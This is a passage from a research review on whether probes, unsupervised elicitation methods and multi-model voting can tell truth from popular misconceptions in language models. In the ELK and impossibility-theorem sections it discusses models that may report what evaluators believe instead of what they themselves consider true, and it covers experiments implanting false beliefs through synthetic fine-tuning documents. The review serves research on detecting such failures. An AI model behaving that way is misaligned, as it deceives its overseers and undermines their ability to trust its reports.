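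Transfer between datasets can be much worse. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA. The probe classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. The wording clues that Namjoo and colleagues found in TruthfulQA could explain much of the drop. When Liu and colleagues trained on more than 40 datasets, accuracy on new kinds of task rose to about 70%. The variety of the data mattered more than the amount, which is consistent with each dataset having its own misleading clues.

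A probe can fail on new data because it learned the wrong weights, or because the model's activations no longer separate true from false. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, isolated the second possibility by fitting new probes to each altered set of statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also estimated roughly how little each version resembled the training text by measuring how improbable it was under the model. For OLMo, whose training data is public, this measure agreed well with counts of how often the phrases appeared in that data.

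Probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false simple statements with an AUC of at least 0.96 when the statements kept their original wording. Across ten models and four datasets, separation got worse as the wording became less familiar, and the decline was about four times as steep on an exam-style test as on the simple statements. The decline was just as bad for questions the model could answer correctly. Translation reduced separation more than the measure of familiarity predicted, while negation barely reduced it.

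A typo doesn't change whether a statement is true or how many people believe it. Haller and colleagues' findings therefore suggest that part of the signal a probe detects is familiarity with particular wording, rather than truth or consensus.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) criticise how researchers build probes. Most probes classify every statement as either true or false, and most read only the last token. The labels also come from people, who can check the facts, while the model may have learned something different or nothing at all. Of these problems, the labels matter most for shared errors. Suppose a probe's training data includes the spinach claim, correctly labelled false, but the model has learned it as fact. Fitting the probe then pushes its weights away from whatever the model uses to represent accepted facts and toward any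 incidental feature that matches the label.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested for ignorance with statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." In 16 open models, common probes often classified these confidently as true or false, even when an added procedure let them abstain. A new probe that reads every token and has a third category, "neither", did better and transferred better to other subjects. With this probe, they also found that the directions for true and false are not simply opposites.

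A "neither" category could help with some unopposed errors, because a probe could then identify claims that the model has no support for. It would probably not help with widely repeated ones, because the recipe sites that credit the invented baker would make that name as common in a model's training data as many real names.

A truth probe can miss a model's error even when the model has the right fact stored. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers that models could recognise as wrong in a separate conversation. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might name Hillary Clinton, though it would give a different birthplace if asked where she was born. When left to continue writing after such an answer, the models retracted it in at most about a quarter of cases.

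Yang and Jia's probes, trained on ordinary questions and answers, were poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers a model would retract. Shifting the activations toward "false" at the last token of an answer caused the models to retract more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones, while shifting them toward "true" brought retractions close to zero. The probes therefore seem to detect what the model is treating as true at that moment, which can differ from what it could work out.

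### Making a falsehood popular

The most direct evidence on the effect of popularity comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025). *Believe It or Not* describes how they trained a model on many texts that repeated a false claim, then examined its activations. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all treated the claim as fact. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for each of 24 claims, ranging from plausible events to plain absurdities.

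A model trained on the false claim that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F used that temperature when it wrote software for an oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. The researchers also told their models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, but this made little difference for most claims. Linear probes often showed that the model represented plausible false claims much as it represented genuine knowledge.

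The model's internal signal changed during fine-tuning, even though the proper temperature for baking a cake stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a probe measures whether a claim is true.

The exceptions are more encouraging. They were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Even after 40,000 documents, the activations for these claims still differed from those for genuine knowledge. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Conflict with the rest of what a model has learned can evidently show up in its activations, and detecting a refutable error would require this. But the pretraining corpus also states the correct law of gravity many times, so the difference could come from that earlier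 majority rather than from a contradiction the model derived.

The experiment tested more than repetition, because the documents gave invented background and reasons for the claim as well as stating it. The model also saw them at the end of training, where they made up half the text, whereas a real misconception is a tiny part of a corpus.

Probes that seem to detect truth may also be detecting plausibility. Marks and Tegmark built a dataset that labels words in non-factual text only as likely or unlikely to come next, according to a model's predictions. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) fitted probes to this dataset, tested them on true and false statements, and found that one type of probe carried over better than another. Because these probes were trained without truth labels, any success they had must come from the overlap between what is likely and what is true. A probe that is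 claimed to detect truth should therefore outperform them.

Bao and colleagues, whose results on negation are among the best evidence for a real truth direction, think their probes are probably "capturing an overlap between widely accepted human beliefs and factual, objective truths". That seems right, but a widely shared error falls outside that overlap because it is accepted but false. On present evidence, a probe is more likely to label such an error true than false, unless the error conflicts with much else that the model has learned. Agreement between probes on two different models would not show that they track truth rather than majority belief, because both models may have learned from the same majority.

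### An experiment that would decide

To separate truth from popularity, researchers would have to control both in a model's pretraining data. They could invent several thousand bridges and give each one two possible opening years. Some texts about a bridge would state one year, and the rest would state the other. Separate records, such as toll accounts and travellers' letters, would fit only one year, and no text would point out which year they support. Because the bridges are fictional, these records would define the true year.

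The researchers would vary the share of texts that give the false year from 10% to 90%. At 50%, as in Krestnikov's mathematical corpora, both years are equally common, so any preference for the right one would have to come from the records. The researchers would fit a probe to bridges where most texts are right and test it on bridges where most are wrong. An AUC near 0 would mean that the probe follows the majority, and an AUC near 1 would mean that it follows the records.

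They could then train a second model on the same corpus with only the records swapped, so that they support the other year. The probe's classifications should reverse if it tracks evidence, and stay the same if it tracks popularity, familiar wording or the general style of the texts.

If the probe sided with the majority, the next step would be to train a second probe on data that included bridges the majority was wrong about. If the second probe worked on new bridges of that kind, that would show that the model had represented the truth and that the first probe had the wrong weights. If it failed, that would suggest that the model had never connected the records with the years, at least in a form a linear probe can detect.

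The probe's output may well match the records when a small majority of texts contradicts them, but match the majority when it is large. The share of texts at which the output switches would then measure how much repetition outweighs a given piece of evidence.

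## Can truth be picked out without truth labels?

Several methods can sort true statements from false ones without truth labels, and one has done about as well as training on correct labels. These methods look for a distinction that a model makes easily and consistently. But a model may separate what people accept from what they reject just as easily and consistently, and nobody has yet shown that the methods pick out truth rather than popular belief when the two conflict.

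### Why people's labels can't reveal their shared errors

Suppose a hundred people label a thousand statements as true or false, and all of them believe that spinach has far more iron than other green vegetables. A majority vote removes random errors, but it still labels the spinach claim true. A classifier can match all the resulting labels by learning what these people believe. If it learned what is true instead, it would disagree with the labels wherever the people share a mistake, so training on the labels favours learning what people believe.

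Using only statements that people label correctly doesn't separate truth from belief, because the two then agree on every label. They also agree in the data for most supervised probes.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to pick out truth without labels. They pointed out that a model trained to imitate people may copy their errors, and that one trained to please human raters may make errors the raters can't detect. They proposed searching the model's activations for a property that truth must have, namely that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

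### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-or-no questions, such as whether spinach has far more iron than other green vegetables. The researchers write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻), and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average "Yes" activations from those for each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then converts each set of activations into a probability, p, that the answer is right.

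Training adjusts the probe's weights to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is a penalty for probabilities that don't add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty unless at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. For the spinach question, some possible outputs would give these losses:

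| p("Yes" is right) | p("No" is right) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, which relies slightly on the correct answers. They also described how statements joined by "and" could, in principle, identify the "true" end without labels.

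Now suppose the probe detects what share of people would accept each answer. If 95% would accept "Yes" and 5% would accept "No", the loss is 0 + 0.05² = 0.0025. A probe that detected the truth with complete certainty would have a loss of 0, which is only slightly lower. If the model were only 90% sure of the truth, a probe that reported this would have a higher loss, 0.01. Some people will agree with both a claim and its negation if the wording is right, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%. But even if 15% accepted "No" while 95% accepted "Yes", the loss would be only about 0.03.

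Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. They also put several wrongly answered questions before each new one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore seem to contain information missing from the output. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop.

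The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive and choosing a sensible ending for a story. A careful reader would usually get these right, so the results can't show whether the probes detected what is true or what a person would say.

### Other features with the same loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

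The proof shows that such probes are possible, but whether training finds them depends on which features stand out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to film reviews and giving them to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell the two words apart perfectly.

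Another experiment comes closer to testing popular belief. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." It then gave her opinion of the review, "positive" or "negative", which the researchers had assigned at random. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the same word appeared in both her opinion and the answer being tested.

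A further experiment avoided that problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being tested. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed that Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave her wrong answers about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right topic.

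On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, accuracy was poor with a plain prompt but improved when the prompt included an instruction to answer literally and avoid common myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't matter if the method detects what the model knows. The instruction to avoid myths also already hints that popular answers may be wrong, which is a further problem when the method is meant to detect shared errors.

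Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency checks to have the same weakness. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and superstitious people helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that few features would be consistent in this way, so researchers could list them all and identify the model's own knowledge among them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, and even if it were, popular belief would probably be on it because it is useful for predicting what people write.

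### What the model knows and what a person would think

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had already described the difficulty of separating a model's knowledge from human belief. They imagined a model that predicts what cameras will show. If people choose actions because the predicted footage looks good, they may choose one that tampers with the cameras. The model might represent the tampering internally, and the problem is to train it to report this.

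A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, uses the example of a diamond on a pedestal. A second program, the reporter, reads the predictive model's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" One possible reporter is a direct translator, which converts what the model represents into an answer. Another is a human simulator, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes as taking the observations and filling in the rest as a person would.

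Both reporters answer "yes" while the diamond is there and the camera works. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture, the direct translator answers "no" but the human simulator still answers "yes". People who label the training examples by looking at the same pictures would also answer "yes", so their labels would favour the human simulator.

A popular error in a corpus resembles the false picture. If a model were trained on texts up to 1910, a human simulator would report that spinach is unusually rich in iron, as the newspapers did. A direct translator would report whatever the model had concluded from all the texts, including the chemical analyses. Its report could expose an error that the texts correct or contain the evidence to refute, but only if the model had reached the right conclusion. If the model had learned the newspapers' version, an honest report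 would repeat the error.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked on the problem, offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but its staff found counterexamples to the main types of proposal. One type would penalise a reporter whose internal workings help another program predict what people believe. Training might still produce a human simulator with workings so scrambled that no other program could use them this way, because it could be simpler than a direct translator. These counterexamples are worst-case arguments, so they don't show how often training would go wrong.

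### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this argument into a proof. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the AI system considers it the most probable answer. In their model, an evaluator can observe only some facts about the world, and rewards the system when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. A system is "robustly capable" if it earns as much reward as possible however circumstances change.

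One of their theorems is about evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable system will give the answers the evaluator believes, even when it considers other answers more probable. Suppose an evaluator marks questions with two possible answers and is wrong about 10% of them. If the mistakes are random, the best strategy for a system that knows the truth is to state it, which earns 90% of the rewards. If the evaluator instead always believes the same popular misconceptions, the system can earn 100% by repeating them.

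The main theorem is about evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, developers might train a system only on questions about capital cities and later ask it about spinach. During training, an honest system and one that simulates the evaluator would both earn full rewards. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable system over another, it may therefore produce the simulator.

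The proof assumes that the system and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables, that each question is about the value of one variable, and that the system isn't mistaken about what it observes. Friedl and colleagues say that without shared variables it may be hard even to define an honest answer. The theorem about mistaken evaluators also assumes that an answer affects only the reward.

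The paper's title overstates its result. The theorem shows that training that evaluates systems only by their behaviour can't guarantee honesty. Such training could still produce an honest system, perhaps because honesty is easier for a network to learn than simulating the evaluator. The theorem also doesn't rule out training that uses a system's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues recommend research on that. Contrast-consistent search reads activations and uses no evaluator, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the objection by Farquhar and colleagues still does.

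### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. It gives each possible set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum of ln P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions)

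The constant α sets the relative importance of the two parts. The method counts a contradiction when, for example, two different answers to the same mathematical problem are both labelled "true". Without this check, labelling everything "true" could score highly, because the labels would be easy to predict.

The search usually begins with eight statements labelled at random. At each step, the program picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled statements, and then resolves any contradictions. It keeps the new labels if they raise the score. It sometimes keeps labels that lower the score, but less often as the search continues. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

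They tested Llama 3.1 models on TruthfulQA, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of models trained on existing labels. These labels were the correct answers for TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and individual people's judgements for Alpaca.

| Test | Internal coherence | Existing labels | Contrast-consistent search |
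|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The TruthfulQA result came from a model with 70 billion parameters. On a model with 8 billion, the method did moderately worse than training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The chatbot matched a version trained with human labels on average score, but scored lower on mathematics and coding.

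The method did no better than guessing on a task designed to defeat it. The researchers created pairs of poems and defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no basis for associating the sun with good poetry. The method can therefore only bring out a distinction that is already prominent in the model.

Popular belief could be such a distinction. A hundred claims, many of them popular falsehoods, could be labeled according to popular belief or according to the truth, and neither set of labels need contain a contradiction. If the model predicts each label with probability 0.9 in the first set and 0.8 in the second, the log probabilities sum to −10.5 and −22.3, so popular belief gets the higher score. If those probabilities were reversed, the true labels would score higher, because the score depends only on how well the model predicts the labels.

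Another result from Wen and colleagues suggests that their method's mistakes are not random. They added random errors to correct labels until those labels were only as accurate as the method's own. The method's labels still gave better results when used as examples in prompts. The researchers suspect that this is because the method's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. Any misconception that is part of that understanding would then probably remain in the labels.

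### When another feature stands out more than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested on Llama 3.1 8B whether such methods still work when another feature stands out more than truth. The methods included contrast-consistent search and probes trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. For the full stress tests, they replaced internal coherence maximization with a method that needs less compute. It repeatedly puts the model's own labels into the prompt, and earlier work had found it to be about as accurate.

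Canavan and colleagues showed the model a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, and added to the prompt that a professor had given one of the two answers, which they chose at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion stood out more to the model than these changes in style.

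They also used LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had a label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt asked about political leaning, and nearly every method's answers still did when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. In a similar experiment with comments from news sites, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

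Contrast-consistent search became significantly worse at ranking correct GSM8K solutions above incorrect ones when all the solutions used for training were correct. This matters for popular claims because most claims that people repeat are true, so an unlabelled collection of them would contain few falsehoods. Canavan and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter model on a mix of mathematics problems and political opinions that have no objectively right answer. The methods' confidence was about as high for the opinions as for the mathematics. Similar overconfidence could hide how little support the corpus offers for a false claim that it never contradicts.

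The researchers tried two partial remedies. The first combined 128 or 256 probes, on the theory that at least some would detect the truth, and weighted each probe by either its agreement with the others or its accuracy on the number comparisons. Some of these combinations were the only methods that matched factual correctness better than political leaning when the prompt asked for correctness. The second remedy trained a single probe simultaneously with the contrast-consistent loss on the hard task and correct labels on the easy one. Both remedies improved the results sometimes, but not reliably. The researchers also tried a method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average. It didn't appreciably improve the results in the experiment with the professor.

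The remedies would probably help less against popular belief than against political leaning. Labels on number comparisons can rule out political leaning, because it has nothing to do with whether 7 is greater than 5, but they can't rule out popular belief, because what people believe about such comparisons is also true. Giving more weight to probes that agree with one another wouldn't help either if most of them had detected popular belief.

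### Popular belief as the competing feature

None of these studies tests whether a method finds truth or popular belief when the popular belief is known to be wrong. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might stand out more than truth, but none of their datasets tests this. The professor in their experiment is one person whose opinion appears in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues say in the prompt that everyone agrees with Alice, but her opinions are random and don't come from the training corpus.

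Wen and colleagues also tested their method on deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. The model was right about 80% of the time, the same as with training on correct labels, while human annotators were right 60% of the time. This is good evidence that a method without labels can exceed human judgement. But few texts state who wrote a particular blog post, so the model did not have to reject an answer that its training data repeated.

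Wen and colleagues' TruthfulQA result comes closest to showing that a model can detect widely repeated false claims, since the test consists of real misconceptions. They argue that leakage of the questions into the training data is unlikely to explain the result, because the model got only about 60% right before they applied their method and because they had changed the format. That makes simple memorisation less likely, but the training data could still have contained the corrections in other texts. The labels could also have followed the wording of the answers rather than their truth, since true answers in TruthfulQA contain more negations.

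The way researchers score contrast-consistent search creates a further problem. On a test containing only popular falsehoods and unpopular truths, a probe that follows popular belief would get every answer wrong. But if the researchers tried both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the probe's outputs and reported the better score, as Burns and colleagues did, the same probe would get 100%.

A fair test would have equal numbers of popular truths, popular falsehoods, unpopular truths and unpopular falsehoods. A probe that followed popular belief would score 50% whichever way its output was read, while one that followed the truth would score 100%. The corpus of invented bridges and their opening years could supply all four kinds of claim.

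## Does asking more models, or asking more often, help?

Voting removes mistakes that vary from one answer to the next, so it often helps in mathematics. It does little to correct mistakes that one model makes nearly every time or that most models share. A falsehood that the training data widely repeats is likely to cause both kinds of mistake.

### Why voting works in mathematics

A model that samples its words can give different answers to the same question. In a technique called self-consistency, a program asks one model the same question many times and returns the most common final answer. A program can also take a vote across several models. Neither kind of vote requires answers already labeled true or false.

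Arithmetic slips tend to lead to different wrong numbers, so the right number can be the most common answer even when most answers are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer is the same. If a model is right 40% of the time, the majority of 25 answers is right only about 15% of the time. More samples show more clearly which answer the model gives most often, but they add no evidence about whether that answer is true.

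In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a model's answers by substituting a solution into an equation or running a program on test cases. A model that is right only 5% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 25 attempts about 72% of the time. A checker can find that correct answer, which a vote would probably discard.

Voting also helps without a checker. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, took eight answers per problem from eight open models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the majority vote removed about a quarter of the errors in single answers.

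Some of the models could answer with or without reasoning in writing first. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the models reasoned first. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the share of pairs of wrong answers that matched rose from 38% to 51%. That made the remaining errors harder to outvote, but reasoning also left fewer of them. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

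### Voting without a way to check

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on questions where a program can't easily check the answer. The paper describes four sets of yes-or-no questions, though its abstract mentions five benchmarks. Three sets have 100 questions each, one on general facts, one on whether a scenario makes sense, and one on events after the models' training data ended. The fourth has 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

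Five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters each answered every question 25 times, which took 25 times the compute of a single answer. The researchers also pooled all 125 answers. No voting rule consistently beat a single answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest model, Qwen3-235B.

| Questions | Single answer | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
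|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 69.9 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| Scenarios | 75.6 | 77.1 | 72.2 | 75.3 |
| Later events | 51.8 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 52.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.4 | 20.2 | 14.6 | 25.4 |

With 100 questions, the margin of error on each voting score is roughly nine points, so the experiment can't rule out a small gain. Some of the losses also look more like a scoring problem than an effect of voting, because they are so similar. On the scenarios, the three other models tested each scored 23 to 24 points lower with majority voting.

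The low scores on Humanity's Last Exam should also be interpreted cautiously. The exam kept questions that leading models had failed, so models were likely to agree on wrong answers there.

Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence didn't help, because confidence tracked agreement nearly as well as it tracked accuracy. In Althoubi's larger test, too, none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain majority vote. In one model, a high log-probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but an incorrect one when it was on.

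To apply the surprisingly popular rule, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked each model what percentage of language models would answer yes. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time. An appendix reports large gains from the rule on that test, but the individual models' scores, which range from 8% to 29%, show no gain. The rule depends on voters having private evidence, which 25 samples from one model lack because they all come from the same parameters.

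The models predicted the vote much better than their confidence predicted whether they were right. This is unsurprising, since pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write.

### How often models make the same mistake

The largest comparison is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

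Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of yes on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for effective votes, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

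Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but those come from a 2014 paper, so they were measured on different questions. The measure can also be high without any shared bias. Suppose two forecasters predict coin tosses, and their forecasts vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance of the outcome, 0.25, is common to both errors, and each forecast adds an independent 0.04. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86.

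Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for rough estimates. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from that average. Averaging more of a model's answers reduces only the error from these deviations.

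For the typical model, 91% of the variance in error came from error shared by all its answers to a question. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been equally likely to err in either direction, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

Different models also erred in the same direction on the same questions. The correlation between their average errors was 0.83, while calculations that limit the influence of extreme questions gave 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were hardly more alike than models from different families. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using five copies of one model, but no combination significantly beat five copies of the best model.

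When copies of a model read one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of their answers fell by 93%. The error they shared stayed almost the same, so the copies reached a consensus without getting much closer to the truth.

These were fairly small models with reasoning turned off. Combining answers has worked better in other estimation tests. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) found that it reduced the average percentage error by up to 37 percentage points. The results are compatible if the answers in that study varied more. Fortuna and Bertalanič also saw one reduction of 22%, on a small set of questions where repeated answers varied more than on the main set.

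### Shared text, hard questions or wrong answer keys

None of these studies shows how much of the correlation comes from shared training text. The questions can also produce it. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one accounts for 75% of mistakes while the others account for 12.5% each. If two models independently get that question wrong, they will choose the same wrong option 59% of the time, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured. The most common wrong option may reflect a misconception in the training text, or it may be the answer that an easy slip leads to. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and doesn't account for some questions being harder.

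The format of a test can also contribute to patterns in models' errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined these patterns in 24 models. After overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which remained when the options were reordered. This pattern depended mostly on one small model.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues replaced the questions with 10,000 strings of random characters and told models to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict, with correlations as high as 0.35. Shared factual knowledge can't explain this agreement. However, the result doesn't show how much the same tendencies affect answers to real questions.

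Wrong answer keys seem to be a minor cause of shared error overall. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for questions where the models agreed with one another but were at least about 30 times too high or too low according to the key. They found 29, or 5.5% of the total. They could independently check the answers to four of these, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 questions reduced the models' average shared error by only about 5%. Bad keys probably matter more among unanimous errors, because good models will all be marked wrong when the key is wrong.

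There is weak evidence that the models inherited some errors from people. On Metaculus questions that closed before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of yes on the same topics as Spiro's three models, with a correlation of 0.87. But that figure is based on five topics, and the correlation was −0.28 for questions that closed later.

A direct test would train some models on the same documents and others on separate documents, then compare how often their errors match. Even that could underestimate the effect of shared claims, because two collections of newspapers from 1910 might have no article in common and still both report that spinach is unusually rich in iron. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using separate training data to make models more independent, but this would help with a widespread error only if the datasets also contained different claims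 about it.

### When a panel of models does better

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found a clear benefit from asking different models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Four panel models (Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once, independently and without seeing those solutions. A program selected the solution whose answer matched the most panel members' answers. The table compares this method's accuracy with that of choosing the most common of Qwen's 12 answers, and with that of a perfect selector, which picks a correct solution whenever there is one.

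| Test | Most common of 12 | Panel | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA (science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The gain on AIME 2024 was six problems out of 30, and the gain on GPQA was not statistically significant. Liu attributes the panel's advantage to less correlated errors. The average correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families.

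Some of the advantage came from adding better models. In a direct vote on AIME 2024, the panel's accuracy fell from 70% to 50% without Claude or Kimi, and rose to 77% without Qwen or DeepSeek. To control for this, Liu compared votes among different models with votes among repeated answers from each of those models. Mixing models still gained 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but on GPQA and AIME 2025 the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points. Liu also notes that a panel doesn't beat its best member when the members differ greatly in ability.

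The results don't really conflict with those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who call yes-or-no questions the most favourable setting for voting. Such questions are arguably the least favourable for a plain majority vote, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer. The panel did best on mathematics, where wrong answers usually differ. A popular misconception is more like a yes-or-no question, since most people who are wrong give the same answer.

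Liu's panel of four models shows this limit on other subjects. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, they agreed on an answer marked wrong for 6 of 198 questions. Two of those answers were correct but in a different format, and a third gave the right energy per mole where the key gave it per gram. A more convincing example of a shared error is a particle accelerator problem, where all four models made the same assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

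### Disagreement as a warning

If two models give incompatible answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong. Disagreement can therefore show where to look for errors, even when a vote can't determine which answer is right. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example from software translation. The researchers were trying out a second model to save money, and it behaved differently on one piece of code. That difference led them to discover the first faulty translation that had passed as correct.

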